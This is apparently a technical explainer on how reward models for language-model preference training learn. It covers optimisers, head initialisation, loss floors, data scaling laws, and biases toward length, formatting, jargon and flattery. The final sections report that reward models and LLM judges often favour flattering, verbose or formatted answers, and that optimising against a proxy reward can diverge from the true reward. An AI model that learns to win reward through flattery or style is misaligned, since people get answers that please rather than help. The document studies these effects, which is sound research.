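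Some of the gain may be possible without NormBT. Gradient clipping, which shrinks any update above a set size, raised gemma-2b-it's Reasoning score from 75.4 to 78.0, about half the gain from NormBT. It is also unclear whether NormBT helps with code, the case that motivates it. Accuracy on code stayed at 50% on RM-Bench and at 56% on the coding part of another benchmark, PPE. Accuracy on mathematics rose slightly on both.

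Without the running average to scale the 1/distance weights, gemma-2b-it's Reasoning accuracy fell to 65.0 and its average accuracy to 67.8, well below the 72.3 average with the plain loss. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the average distance between representations, which changes a lot during training. As that distance changes, so does the size of every update, which has the effect of an unplanned change in the learning rate.

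### The head and the backbone

When the backbone is trained along with the head, the head's weights determine how the backbone's representations change. The gradient of a score with respect to the representation h is the head's weight vector w, so each update changes the backbone to move the chosen response's h along w and the rejected response's h in the opposite direction.

When the reward head's weight vector w starts at zero, the first update does not change the backbone, because the backbone's gradient is proportional to w. From the second update on, w points along the average difference between the backbone's representations of chosen and rejected responses, and training the backbone starts to enlarge that difference.

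A random head sends the backbone a gradient immediately, but in a direction unrelated to preferences. Training can still lower the loss by changing the backbone's representations of the training texts to fit the arbitrary w. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) calls this feature distortion. It is harmful because training changes the representations of texts like the training data more than those of unfamiliar texts, so a head that fits the former fits the latter badly.

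A three-parameter network is enough to show the effect. The input has two components, x₁ and x₂. The backbone computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies it by v. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, which gives the ideal feature, and the correct output is always twice that feature. All the training inputs have x₂ = 0, and the loss is the squared error.

- If only the head learns, it reaches v = 2. The network is then right on every input, including those with x₂ above zero.
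- If everything learns together from v = 0, the gradients make v and b₁ grow together. Training ends at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60, whose product is the required 2. But b₂ never received a gradient and is still 1, so on the input (0, 1) the network gives 1.25 instead of 2.

The second run started from a zero head. The first update then leaves the backbone unchanged, but a zero head is as far from the right head as many random ones are, and the backbone changes in later updates while the head is still learning. Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error on unfamiliar inputs that covers both zero and random heads. The bound depends on how badly the starting head is aligned with the ideal one, and it holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it. The proof assumes a two-layer linear network and squared error, neither of which applies to a reward model.

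"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" proposes training the head alone first and then the whole network, so that the head's weights already point in a useful direction when the backbone starts to change. The paper tests this on image classification, where the labels are object categories, not preferences. Averaged over ten test sets that differed from the training data, full training reached 59.3% accuracy, a head on a frozen backbone 66.2%, and the two-stage method 68.9%. On data like the training set, full training reached 85.1% and the frozen backbone 82.9%. The two-stage method also changed the representations between 10 and 100 times less than full training did.

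Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, looked for the same effect in reward models. They trained gemma-2B-it on Unified-Feedback with a frozen backbone and again with a trainable one. They tested both versions on pairs from Unified-Feedback and from two other sources, HHH-Alignment (which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT-Bench (where people judged the responses).

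The GRM method keeps the language model's original output layer next to the score head and adds a second loss that trains the network to still assign a high probability to the chosen response. This loss, which has a weight of only 0.01, is meant to keep the representations useful for producing text while the score head learns.

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
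|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Trained backbone | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Trained backbone | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Trained backbone | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
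| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

Training the backbone on 8,000 pairs improved results on familiar data but lowered the HHH-Alignment score by 3.7 points, a pattern that Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts. The two methods were level on MT-Bench, which counts against Yang and colleagues' reading of the drop as evidence of distortion on unfamiliar data generally. By 40,000 pairs, the trained backbone was ahead on every test. The comparison is also imperfect because the frozen model had a nonlinear head and the trained one had a linear head.

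GRM did better than both at every size, and it beat the trained backbone on HHH-Alignment by 6 to 9 points. This fits the distortion account but doesn't prove it, since the extra loss also gives the network a second way to learn from the chosen responses. The simplest experiment, training the reward model's head alone before training the backbone with it, is missing.

### Adam's first steps

So far each step has been the learning rate times the gradient. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale the gradient separately for every parameter. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, set out the rule. For a parameter with gradient g, the optimizer keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

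m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Both start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Adam corrects for this by dividing m by 1 − β₁^t and v by 1 − β₂^t at step t. It then changes the parameter by −η × m / (√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. (AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.)

At Adam's first step, the corrected averages are exactly g and g². The change is −η × g/|g|, so every parameter moves up or down by the full learning rate, however small its gradient is. In the three-pair example, the head becomes (η, η), whereas plain gradient descent gave (0.5, 0.3). Pairs 1 and 2 get a gap of 4η, and pair 3 gets a gap of zero. The head's direction after this step depends only on the sign of each component of the average difference.

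Multiplying the whole loss by a constant makes no difference under Adam, as Kosson and colleagues point out, so summing the losses of a batch instead of averaging them leaves the updates unchanged. Xie and colleagues trained NormBT with plain gradient descent plus momentum. Under Adam, distant pairs would still dominate close ones within a batch, so NormBT would still have an imbalance to correct. But its failure without the running average may be due in large part to the optimizer, because Adam would have cancelled most of a slow drift in the overall scale.

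Adam also removes most of the protection that a small head gives the backbone. Under plain gradient descent, a head with tiny weights means tiny gradients for the backbone, which starts to move only as the head grows. Under Adam, the backbone's parameters move by the full learning rate at step one even if the random head is minute, as long as the gradients are well above ε. With an all-zero head they stay put at step one. At step two, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, they move by

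η × √(1 + β₂) / (1 + β₁) = 0.73η

So the zero head buys a single step.

The head changes slowly at the learning rates developers use for whole networks. The weights in Ziegler and colleagues' random head have a typical size of about 0.028, and one Adam step at their learning rate changes a weight by less than a thousandth of that. Even if a weight moved in the same direction at all 1,875 steps of an epoch, it would change by only 0.033. The random starting direction therefore remains a large part of the head for most of such a run, and the backbone has to adapt to it.

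The gap can still change faster than these figures suggest because all the weights change together. If the two representations typically differ by 0.45 in each component, as assumed earlier for the starting loss, one step of the head alone can raise a pair's gap by up to 0.008. Raising the gap by 1 would take over 120 such steps, not counting any contribution from the backbone's hundreds of millions of parameters.

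The first Adam steps are also larger than later ones when the gradients are mostly noise. After many steps, random gradients largely cancel in the average m, which makes the updates small. At step one there is nothing to cancel. Kosson and colleagues calculate that, for purely random gradients, the correction of m enlarges the update at step t by a factor of

√((1 + β₁^t) / (1 − β₁^t))

If gradients are independent with mean zero, Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and a constant learning rate makes a typical update about 4.4 times as large at the first step as later in training, 1.4 times at the tenth and 1.1 times at the twentieth. If the gradients all agree, early and late updates are the same size. A reward model's early gradients probably lie between these two cases, since the average difference between chosen and rejected responses is the same from batch to batch but small batches estimate it poorly.

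*AdamD* (2021) proposes keeping the correction of v and dropping the correction of m, which makes the first step 0.1η instead of η. Kosson and colleagues tested a related idea on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, trained on web text with no preference data, by using an optimizer that fixes the total size of every update. The model still did better when the learning rate started low and rose gradually, so large first steps were only part of the problem. They found two further causes: the early updates were large relative to the small initial weights, and the gradients of different examples were so alike at the start that the network's internal representations changed too quickly.

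## How fast the loss falls, and how far it can fall

On human labels the pairwise loss cannot fall to zero, because people disagree about many pairs. Suppose a labeller picks the more popular of two responses with probability q, and a model gives that response probability p. The expected loss on the pair is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q, so the best possible model predicts the split of opinion exactly. The loss that remains is the entropy of q:

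H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

If q is the same for every pair, no model's average loss on new pairs can fall below H(q), whatever its size or amount of training data. Its loss on the training pairs can fall lower, but only if it memorises their labels.

| q | Best score gap, ln(q / (1 − q)) | Lowest possible loss, H(q) | Fall from chance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.688 | 0.005 |
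| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.647 | 0.046 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.562 | 0.131 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

A good run on human labels may therefore lower the loss only from 0.69 to about 0.6. The reward gaps that minimize the loss are also small. If q is 0.70 and a model gives every pair a gap of 4 in the right direction, its loss is 1.22, far above the untrained model's 0.69.

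A fall this small is hard to see in a training log. At q = 0.70 and the best gap, the loss falls by only 0.08 in total. The loss on a single pair has a standard deviation of 0.39, so the average over a batch of 64 has a standard error of about 0.05. Developers need either a smoothed curve or a few thousand held-out pairs to follow the fall.

### From labeller agreement to a floor

Teams rarely measure q. They usually measure how often two people give the same label, which happens when both side with the majority or both side with the minority:

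agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

The labellers in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair was equally contentious, that rate gives q = 0.84 and a loss floor of 0.45. The floor would be 0.38 if the labellers were instead unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, which would produce the same agreement rate. These are the two extremes, so the true floor for that rate lies between them.

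Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found much lower agreement, about 63%, between researchers at the AI company Anthropic and the crowdworkers who labelled its data (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The same calculation gives a floor between 0.51 and 0.56, but this estimate is rougher because the two groups may have applied different standards and the comparison covered only about 320 examples.

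The loss of real models stops falling some way above the floor. A calibrated model, for example, is right 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.70. Its loss is at most the entropy of its accuracy. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4% accuracy, so their loss would be at most 0.59 if they were calibrated. The loss is below this limit if a model's confidence varies from pair to pair. For example, a calibrated model that is 60% sure on half the pairs and 84% sure on the other half has an accuracy of 72% and a loss of 0.56.

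### The plateau below 2,000 comparisons

Researchers can remove human disagreement by replacing the human labellers with a large reward model, called a gold reward model, which can produce as many labels as they like. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the 6-billion-parameter reward model of Ouyang and colleagues as the gold model. It labelled the higher-scoring response in each of 100,000 pairs as the preferred one. The researchers held out 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on different amounts of the data.

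With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the loss was barely better than chance at any model size. Above that, every model improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster. The labels had no noise, so label noise can't explain the plateau.

Part of the explanation may be the shape of the loss. Near 50% accuracy, the entropy is roughly

ln 2 − 2 × (accuracy − 0.5)²

so the first few points of accuracy hardly show. A calibrated model that ranks 55% of pairs correctly, with equal confidence on each, has a loss only 0.005 below chance. Going from 70% to 75% lowers the loss by 0.049, about ten times as much. A flat loss curve can therefore hide some early learning, and a plot of ranking accuracy would show it sooner.

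Gao and colleagues tested another explanation, that a small dataset gives the reward model too few updates. They trained for four epochs instead of one, which gives four times as many updates on the same pairs. This didn't change the gold score, which is the gold model's rating of the responses that result from optimising against the new reward model. One epoch on four times as much data gave a substantially better score. This points to a shortage of different comparisons, but the extra epochs could have changed the held-out loss without affecting the gold score.

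Surprisingly, larger models did not leave the plateau much earlier. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be an artefact of their set-up. The 2,000 figure is therefore a poor guide to how much data another model needs, especially one already trained on other preferences.

### How much reward more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. The formula predicts how much a reward model can improve the responses people get, as judged by the gold model, but does not predict the loss.

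The theory treats the problem as picking the best item from a large collection. It assumes that the real scores of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of the responses suit any given prompt.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The labels contain no information about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average.
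2. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. The best possible gain is the expected maximum of that many normal draws, which is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).
3. A simple scheme comes close to this limit. With M comparisons one can compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full order, and then pick the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt. For large M this gains about σ√(2 ln(p√(2M))), which is smaller than the limit by a factor of at most about √2.

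There is a second limit. Let K be the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the improved system's choice of responses departs from the original model's. The gain cannot exceed σ√(2K). The lower of the two limits applies, so the gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

More optimisation therefore stops helping once K reaches about ln(pM), and more data stops helping if K is too small.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and had a language model write 600 responses to each. They split these into 300 separate pairs per prompt, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for one epoch, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each batch held 600 comparisons from two prompts, so the smallest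 run had one update and the largest had 500.

They then tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The reward model picked the best of N responses, the gold model scored the pick, and the researchers recorded the highest average gain over all values of N. They fitted a + b√(ln M) to ten of these peaks. For the smallest model, this fit accounted for 99.2% of the variation (R² = 0.992), compared with 80.3% for a fit to √M and 57.1% for a fit to M.

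Returns diminish steeply. The quantity √(ln M) is 2.53 at 600 comparisons, 3.21 at 30,000 and 3.55 at 300,000, so going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by half as much as going from 600 to 30,000.

The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. For the smallest model, a plain ln M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, because √(ln M) and ln M are almost linear functions of each other over this range. But statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger models with clean labels.

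Aouad and colleagues also sampled noisy labels by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the gold scores, which reversed 33.6% of the labels. The fits were slightly worse, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963, so the 97% to 99% in their abstract applies only to clean labels. With noise, ln M fitted the smallest model slightly better than √(ln M).

The experiment also doesn't show whether the number of comparisons or the number of prompts matters. Every prompt contributed exactly 300 comparisons, so the run with 500 times as many comparisons also had 500 times as many prompts. Collecting 300,000 comparisons on two prompts might help far less than collecting them on 1,000. All the labels came from one model, and Aouad and colleagues say that human preferences still need to be tested.

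### Accuracy gained per doubling of human data

The older results for human labels are accuracy figures. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

Bai and colleagues followed with a formula for conversations in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two replies. They trained seven reward models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, for one epoch at a fixed learning rate. Under those conditions a model halfway through its run is the same as one that has finished a run on half the data, so a single learning curve also shows the effect of dataset size. With P parameters and D comparisons, they found

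accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

They give no base for the logarithm, and the base matters a great deal.

| | Natural logarithm | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from doubling D | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Gain from doubling P | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Data needed to go from 72% to 75% | 7.4 times as much | 100 times as much |

The natural logarithm is the usual convention in machine learning, and it gives a gain per doubling close to the 1.1 points that Stiennon and colleagues found. This match is only weak evidence for the natural logarithm, because the two teams studied different tasks. In either base, doubling the data helps about twice as much as doubling the model, whereas for summaries doubling the model helped more.

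At 72% accuracy, a gain of one percentage point lowers the loss by only about 0.01, assuming the model is calibrated and equally confident on every pair. Calibration is a fair assumption here because Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on the helpfulness data were very well calibrated.

With natural logarithms, the formula gives a model with 10¹¹ parameters an accuracy of 66% after 2,000 comparisons, when the models of Gao and colleagues were only starting to do better than chance. A likely reason for the difference is that Bai and colleagues had already trained their models on comparisons made from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The formula therefore describes how a model with some knowledge of preferences improves, and a developer starting from a plain language model should expect slower progress at first.

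The formula fits comparisons about helpfulness, but not every other kind of comparison. When Bai and colleagues mixed in comparisons about harmful replies, the trends became less regular. On the summary comparisons released by Stiennon and colleagues, the learning curves changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be because a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the summaries, but they did not test this.

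### Fifteen million forum votes

The largest published run of this kind used forum votes as labels. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University collected about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The question was the prompt, and the chosen response was the answer with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one if the asker had accepted it).

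The researchers chose StackExchange after training a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The StackExchange model reached 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Training on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics site alone gave 83.3%, although most of the benchmark does not involve mathematics.

Pairs with close votes were nearly as useful for training as pairs with lopsided votes. Models trained on pairs decided by one or two votes did worse on RewardBench than models trained on pairs decided by eleven or more (79.9% against 85.2%), but better on RM-Bench (75.2% against 71.1%).

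Wang and colleagues also tried removing pairs in which an existing reward model scored the answer with fewer votes higher. This raised the Quora model's RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4%, but the StackExchange model's only from 84.4% to 84.9%. They argue against such filtering because it trains the new model to reproduce the old one's preferences.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, each trained for 1,536 updates of about 10,000 pairs. The learning rate rose over the first tenth of training and then stayed constant. No pair appeared twice, so each batch's loss was measured on pairs the model had not yet trained on, and memorising earlier labels could not lower it much.

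The training loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so doubling the pairs from 1 million to 2 million lowers the loss as much as doubling them from 7 million to 14 million. Most of the fall therefore comes early, and a curve that looks flat on a linear axis may still be falling steadily on a logarithmic one.

### The sudden drop at 12.6 million pairs

The 72-billion-parameter run departed from this curve late in training, when the loss dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million pairs, or roughly update 1,260. The gradient spiked at the same time, then quickly settled. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany". They think the spike marks the discovery of a steep downhill direction, and the drop shows that the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences.

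Chance variation between batches is an unlikely cause unless the drop was tiny, because the average loss over 10,000 pairs has a standard error of only about 0.004. But several other explanations fit a single run equally well. The data may have become easier at that point, perhaps because the pairs were not in fully random order. One unusual batch may have produced a very large gradient that happened to move the parameters to better values. A restart or a numerical fault could also leave a spike in the log.

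Repeating the run with the pairs in a new order would help distinguish some of these explanations for the drop in loss. If particular pairs caused the drop, it should move when those pairs move, and smaller models trained in the original order should show it at the same place. If the drop came from a threshold in learning, it should occur after a similar number of pairs in any order. Wang and colleagues do not report repeating the run this way.

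Wang and colleagues' later experiments partly test whether the drop brought a much better representation. They took copies of the 72-billion-parameter model after 5, 10 and 15 million pairs and trained each one further on other preference data. Only the last copy came from after the drop, so if the representation had become much better, that copy should have done much better than the other two. They instead describe substantial gains by 5 million pairs and a consistent improvement after that on tests with correct answers, while the other results fluctuated.

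### Which test losses kept falling

A falling training loss did not guarantee better results on other data. Wang and colleagues measured the pairwise loss on 12 test sets of three kinds, and the results depended heavily on how each set's labels were produced.

| Test sets | Source of the labels | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: one response has a planted error, is off-topic or is incomplete | How the pair was built | Falls | Falls | Falls |
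| Objective: code, mathematics, knowledge, following instructions | Answer keys and program checks | No improvement | Falls slightly on some, rises on harder ones | Falls on all |
| Subjective: which response is better overall | Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No improvement | Flat or rising | Flat or rising |

On the adversarial tests, the loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by the same percentage. The loss can keep falling this way for a long time on tests with definite answers, because the lowest possible loss (the entropy floor) is close to zero there. The floor is much higher on subjective tests, so the curve has to flatten sooner.

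The floor does not explain why some subjective losses rose. One possible cause is that the score gaps grew during training, which increases the loss from every disagreement with a labeller. Wang and colleagues investigated another possible cause, that the model and the labellers valued style differently.

They measured style by a response's length and its number of lists, headings and bold passages. For each test pair they combined the model's score gap d with the differences in style, z:

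adjusted gap = αd + β · z

They chose α and β to give the lowest loss on the test labels, and compared that loss with the loss when β was zero. If the two differ a lot, style accounts for many of the labels the model gets wrong.

The adjustment made little difference for the trained annotators of HelpSteer2, a dataset with strict guidelines and several annotators per response, but a large difference for Arena users and GPT-4. That difference grew with training and model size. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind.

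More training still didn't lower the adjusted loss on subjective tests. Growing gaps can't be the reason, because fitting α corrects for their overall size. Wang and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but they suspect that forum voters and the test labellers differ in more than style.

The model relied less on style as training went on. Its preference for longer answers was stronger than the voters' at first, then declined with more data and larger models. On held-out forum pairs where voters chose the longer answer, accuracy was already 82% very early and stayed roughly level. Where they chose the shorter answer, accuracy began at 57% and rose with the logarithm of the data, so most of the later gain came from these pairs. A model that used only length would have scored 0% on them, so the model must already have learned something else when it scored 57%.

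These differences affect how much data is worth using. Wang and colleagues had their models pick the best of 256 responses and asked language models to judge the picks. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge simply names the better output, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 600,000 pairs. On Arena Hard, where the judge's instructions ask for concise answers, results kept improving until 10 million pairs.

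Training on forum data first also improved the results of later training on other preference data, especially when that data was scarce. After further training on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model ranked 69.3% of RM-Bench's code pairs correctly, compared with 60.8% for a model that had skipped the forum stage. With 800,000 pairs from RLHFlow, which Wang and colleagues class as human preference data, the scores were 73.5% with forum training and 72.2% without it.

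## Which preferences are learned first

A reward model learns some differences between good and bad answers long before others. In the three-pair example, the head relied mainly on length at first, although only correctness predicted every label. The order depends on both the labels and the backbone, which represents some distinctions much more strongly than others before reward training begins.

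### What makes a feature fast to learn

Suppose a feature such as length differs between the two responses in a share c of the pairs, always by s units in the representation. In a share a of those pairs, the chosen response has more of it. Let g be the score gap that the feature's weight gives to the response with more of it. If only the score head learns and no other feature matters, the update rule for a linear head gives

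rate of growth of g = c × s² × (a − σ(g))

Growth stops when σ(g) = a, so the labels alone determine how much the feature counts in the end. The other two quantities affect only how fast it grows. A feature that the backbone represents twice as strongly grows four times as fast at the start but stops at the same value of g.

In a made-up example, the two responses in every pair differ in length by 2 units, and the longer one wins 60% of the time. They differ in correctness in only 30% of the pairs, and by 1 unit, but in those pairs the labeller picks the correct response 95% of the time. Training time is again the learning rate times the number of steps.

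| Training time | Gap from length | Gap from correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.41 | 1.82 |
| Limit | 0.41 | 2.94 |

Length affects the reward more than correctness until shortly after time 3, but correctness ends up with seven times the effect of length. Stopping training at time 1 would produce a model that mostly rewards length, even with correct labels. Adam's first step reduces length's lead from about 3:1 to 2:1 because it changes both weights by the same amount.

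The formula considers each feature separately. If longer answers are also more often correct, the model at first attributes some of the effect of correctness to length, as in the three-pair example.

A theory of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to prefer simple rules, leads to a similar conclusion. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, so the best rule minimises the length of its own description plus the length needed to describe the labels once the rule is known. For a reward model, the second length is the pairwise loss summed over the pairs. A rule that is right 60% of the time lowers the loss by 0.020 per pair, and one that is right 75% of the time lowers it by 0.131. If the better rule takes 1,000 more units to describe, it gives the shorter total after about 9,000 pairs. Marty and colleagues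 found the predicted switch from simple shortcuts to complex features on a partly synthetic benchmark, not in reward models. Their prediction also compares networks trained on different amounts of data, not stages of a single training run.

### Two backbones with the same training data

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models trained on the same data from different backbones. One started from the instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, and the other from the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The data was about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, a mixture of datasets with human and machine labels. The other settings were also identical, including the pairwise loss, AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001, batches of 16 pairs and two epochs. Both runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added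 weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

The researchers saved a copy of each model every 1,000 updates. Each copy scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then used a dictionary that psychologists had validated to compare how the two models ranked words for agency (individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "family").

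The Llama model ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma model did. The gap was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the first four without closing, and then stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through training.

All of that narrowing happens in the first epoch, before the model has seen any pair twice. At 16 pairs per update, one epoch of 77,000 pairs takes about 4,800 updates, and the last checkpoint, after two epochs, is at update 9,578. A third of the way through is therefore about update 3,200, or 51,000 pairs. The fourth checkpoint, after 64,000 pairs, is also within the first epoch.

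The first checkpoint comes after 16,000 pairs, a fifth of an epoch, so the experiment does not capture the earliest learning. If the score heads started with random weights, as is usual, the untrained models had no systematic preference between "love" and "freedom". The gap must then have formed during the first 1,000 updates, as the heads learned to use inherited representations that already distinguished the two kinds of word.

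The later changes brought the models closer together. Between the first and last checkpoints, "choice" rose in the Gemma model's ranking while "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama model's ranking, "families" and "compromises" rose while "accuracy" fell. But most of the ordering was in place early. The checkpoint at update 4,000 puts two randomly chosen tokens in the same order as the final model about 88% of the time for Llama and 93% for Gemma. These figures include many symbols and word fragments, not just words related to values.

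Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the language models. Among 82 nouns that both vocabularies contain, Llama gave relatively high probabilities to agency words and Gemma to communion words. This held for both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions. Ten leading public reward models built on the two families differed in the same way across 54 versions of the question, so the pattern isn't specific to one wording or one training run.

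### How much data closes the gap

More preference data reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma. Christian and colleagues repeated the training on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback and concluded that mitigating the gap takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The source of the pairs had little effect on the gap.

A larger dataset also meant more updates, from about 1,600 for the smallest run to 13,000 for the largest. But the number of updates doesn't seem to be what matters, since the gap in the Skywork run persisted through more than 6,000 further updates, mostly on pairs the model had already seen. Closing the gap seems to take new pairs rather than repeated ones, though nobody has tested this with the number of updates held constant.

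A reward model that Christian and colleagues trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B was an exception. It favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma model did. On Skywork its gap did not narrow and may have widened, and after about 100,000 pairs it still differed from both other models. The 100,000 figure therefore applies only to one pair of backbones and one pair of values.

A large gap also remained between the Llama and Gemma versions of Yang and colleagues' GRM after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. GRM is designed to preserve the backbone's ability to produce text, which may also preserve the backbone's preferences. Christian and colleagues say that separating the two effects would take a targeted experiment.

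The main limitation is that one-word answers are very unlike what reward models normally score. Christian and colleagues report that earlier work with longer answers found similar patterns. However, they trained only models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and plotted how scores changed during training for only one question. A model could also keep a strong preference between "love" and "freedom" because ordinary preference pairs contain little information about that choice. Answers differ in length in nearly every pair, so a preference about length may change quite differently during training.

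### Length in the reward models of 2023

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama on three datasets labelled in different ways. WebGPT's labels came from people, StackExchange's from upvotes, and RLCD's from the instructions used to write the two responses, since one instruction asked for a worse answer. To measure reliance on length, the researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt and computed the correlation between length and score.

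They then balanced the data by removing pairs until longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often at each length difference, and trained again.

| Labels | Longer response chosen | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Accuracy, balanced data | Correlation, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (WebGPT) | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Upvotes (StackExchange) | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
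| Writing instructions (RLCD) | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

The correlations look far too large for such mild imbalances, and Singhal and colleagues conclude that the models rely too heavily on length. But correlation measures how much of the variation in scores goes with length (about half for WebGPT), not how much score a longer response gains. A model that has learned little besides length will therefore show a high correlation even if its weight on length is no larger than the labels justify. This may be partly true of the WebGPT model, which has the lowest accuracy and the highest correlation.

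To see which pairs the models learned, the team trained them for five epochs and averaged each training pair's score gap between the chosen and rejected responses over epochs 2 to 5. Most averages were near zero. When an average was far from zero, the model had usually scored the longer response higher, whether that response was the chosen one (a large positive average) or the rejected one (a large negative average).

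This analysis leaves out epoch 1, the only epoch most reward models are trained for. It shows which pairs a model is confident about after it has seen them all at least once, not that length is learned first, as is sometimes claimed. Singhal and colleagues suspected that the model was learning about length from a few easy pairs, so they retrained on the low-confidence half of the data. The correlation with length fell only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD, so the easy pairs can't be the only cause.

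### Formatting, jargon and flattery in finished models

Most work since then has also examined finished models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models trained on Skywork for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs, with disagreements settled by majority vote.

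The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs that tested list formatting, but on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. On flattery, they preferred the agreeable version about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time. Language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

The researchers also looked for the same features in 2,500 Skywork training pairs. When only one response had list formatting, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. Across all the models in the study, the formatted version scored higher in 89.5% of the test pairs, which seems to be a large amplification of the 65.5% preference in the data.

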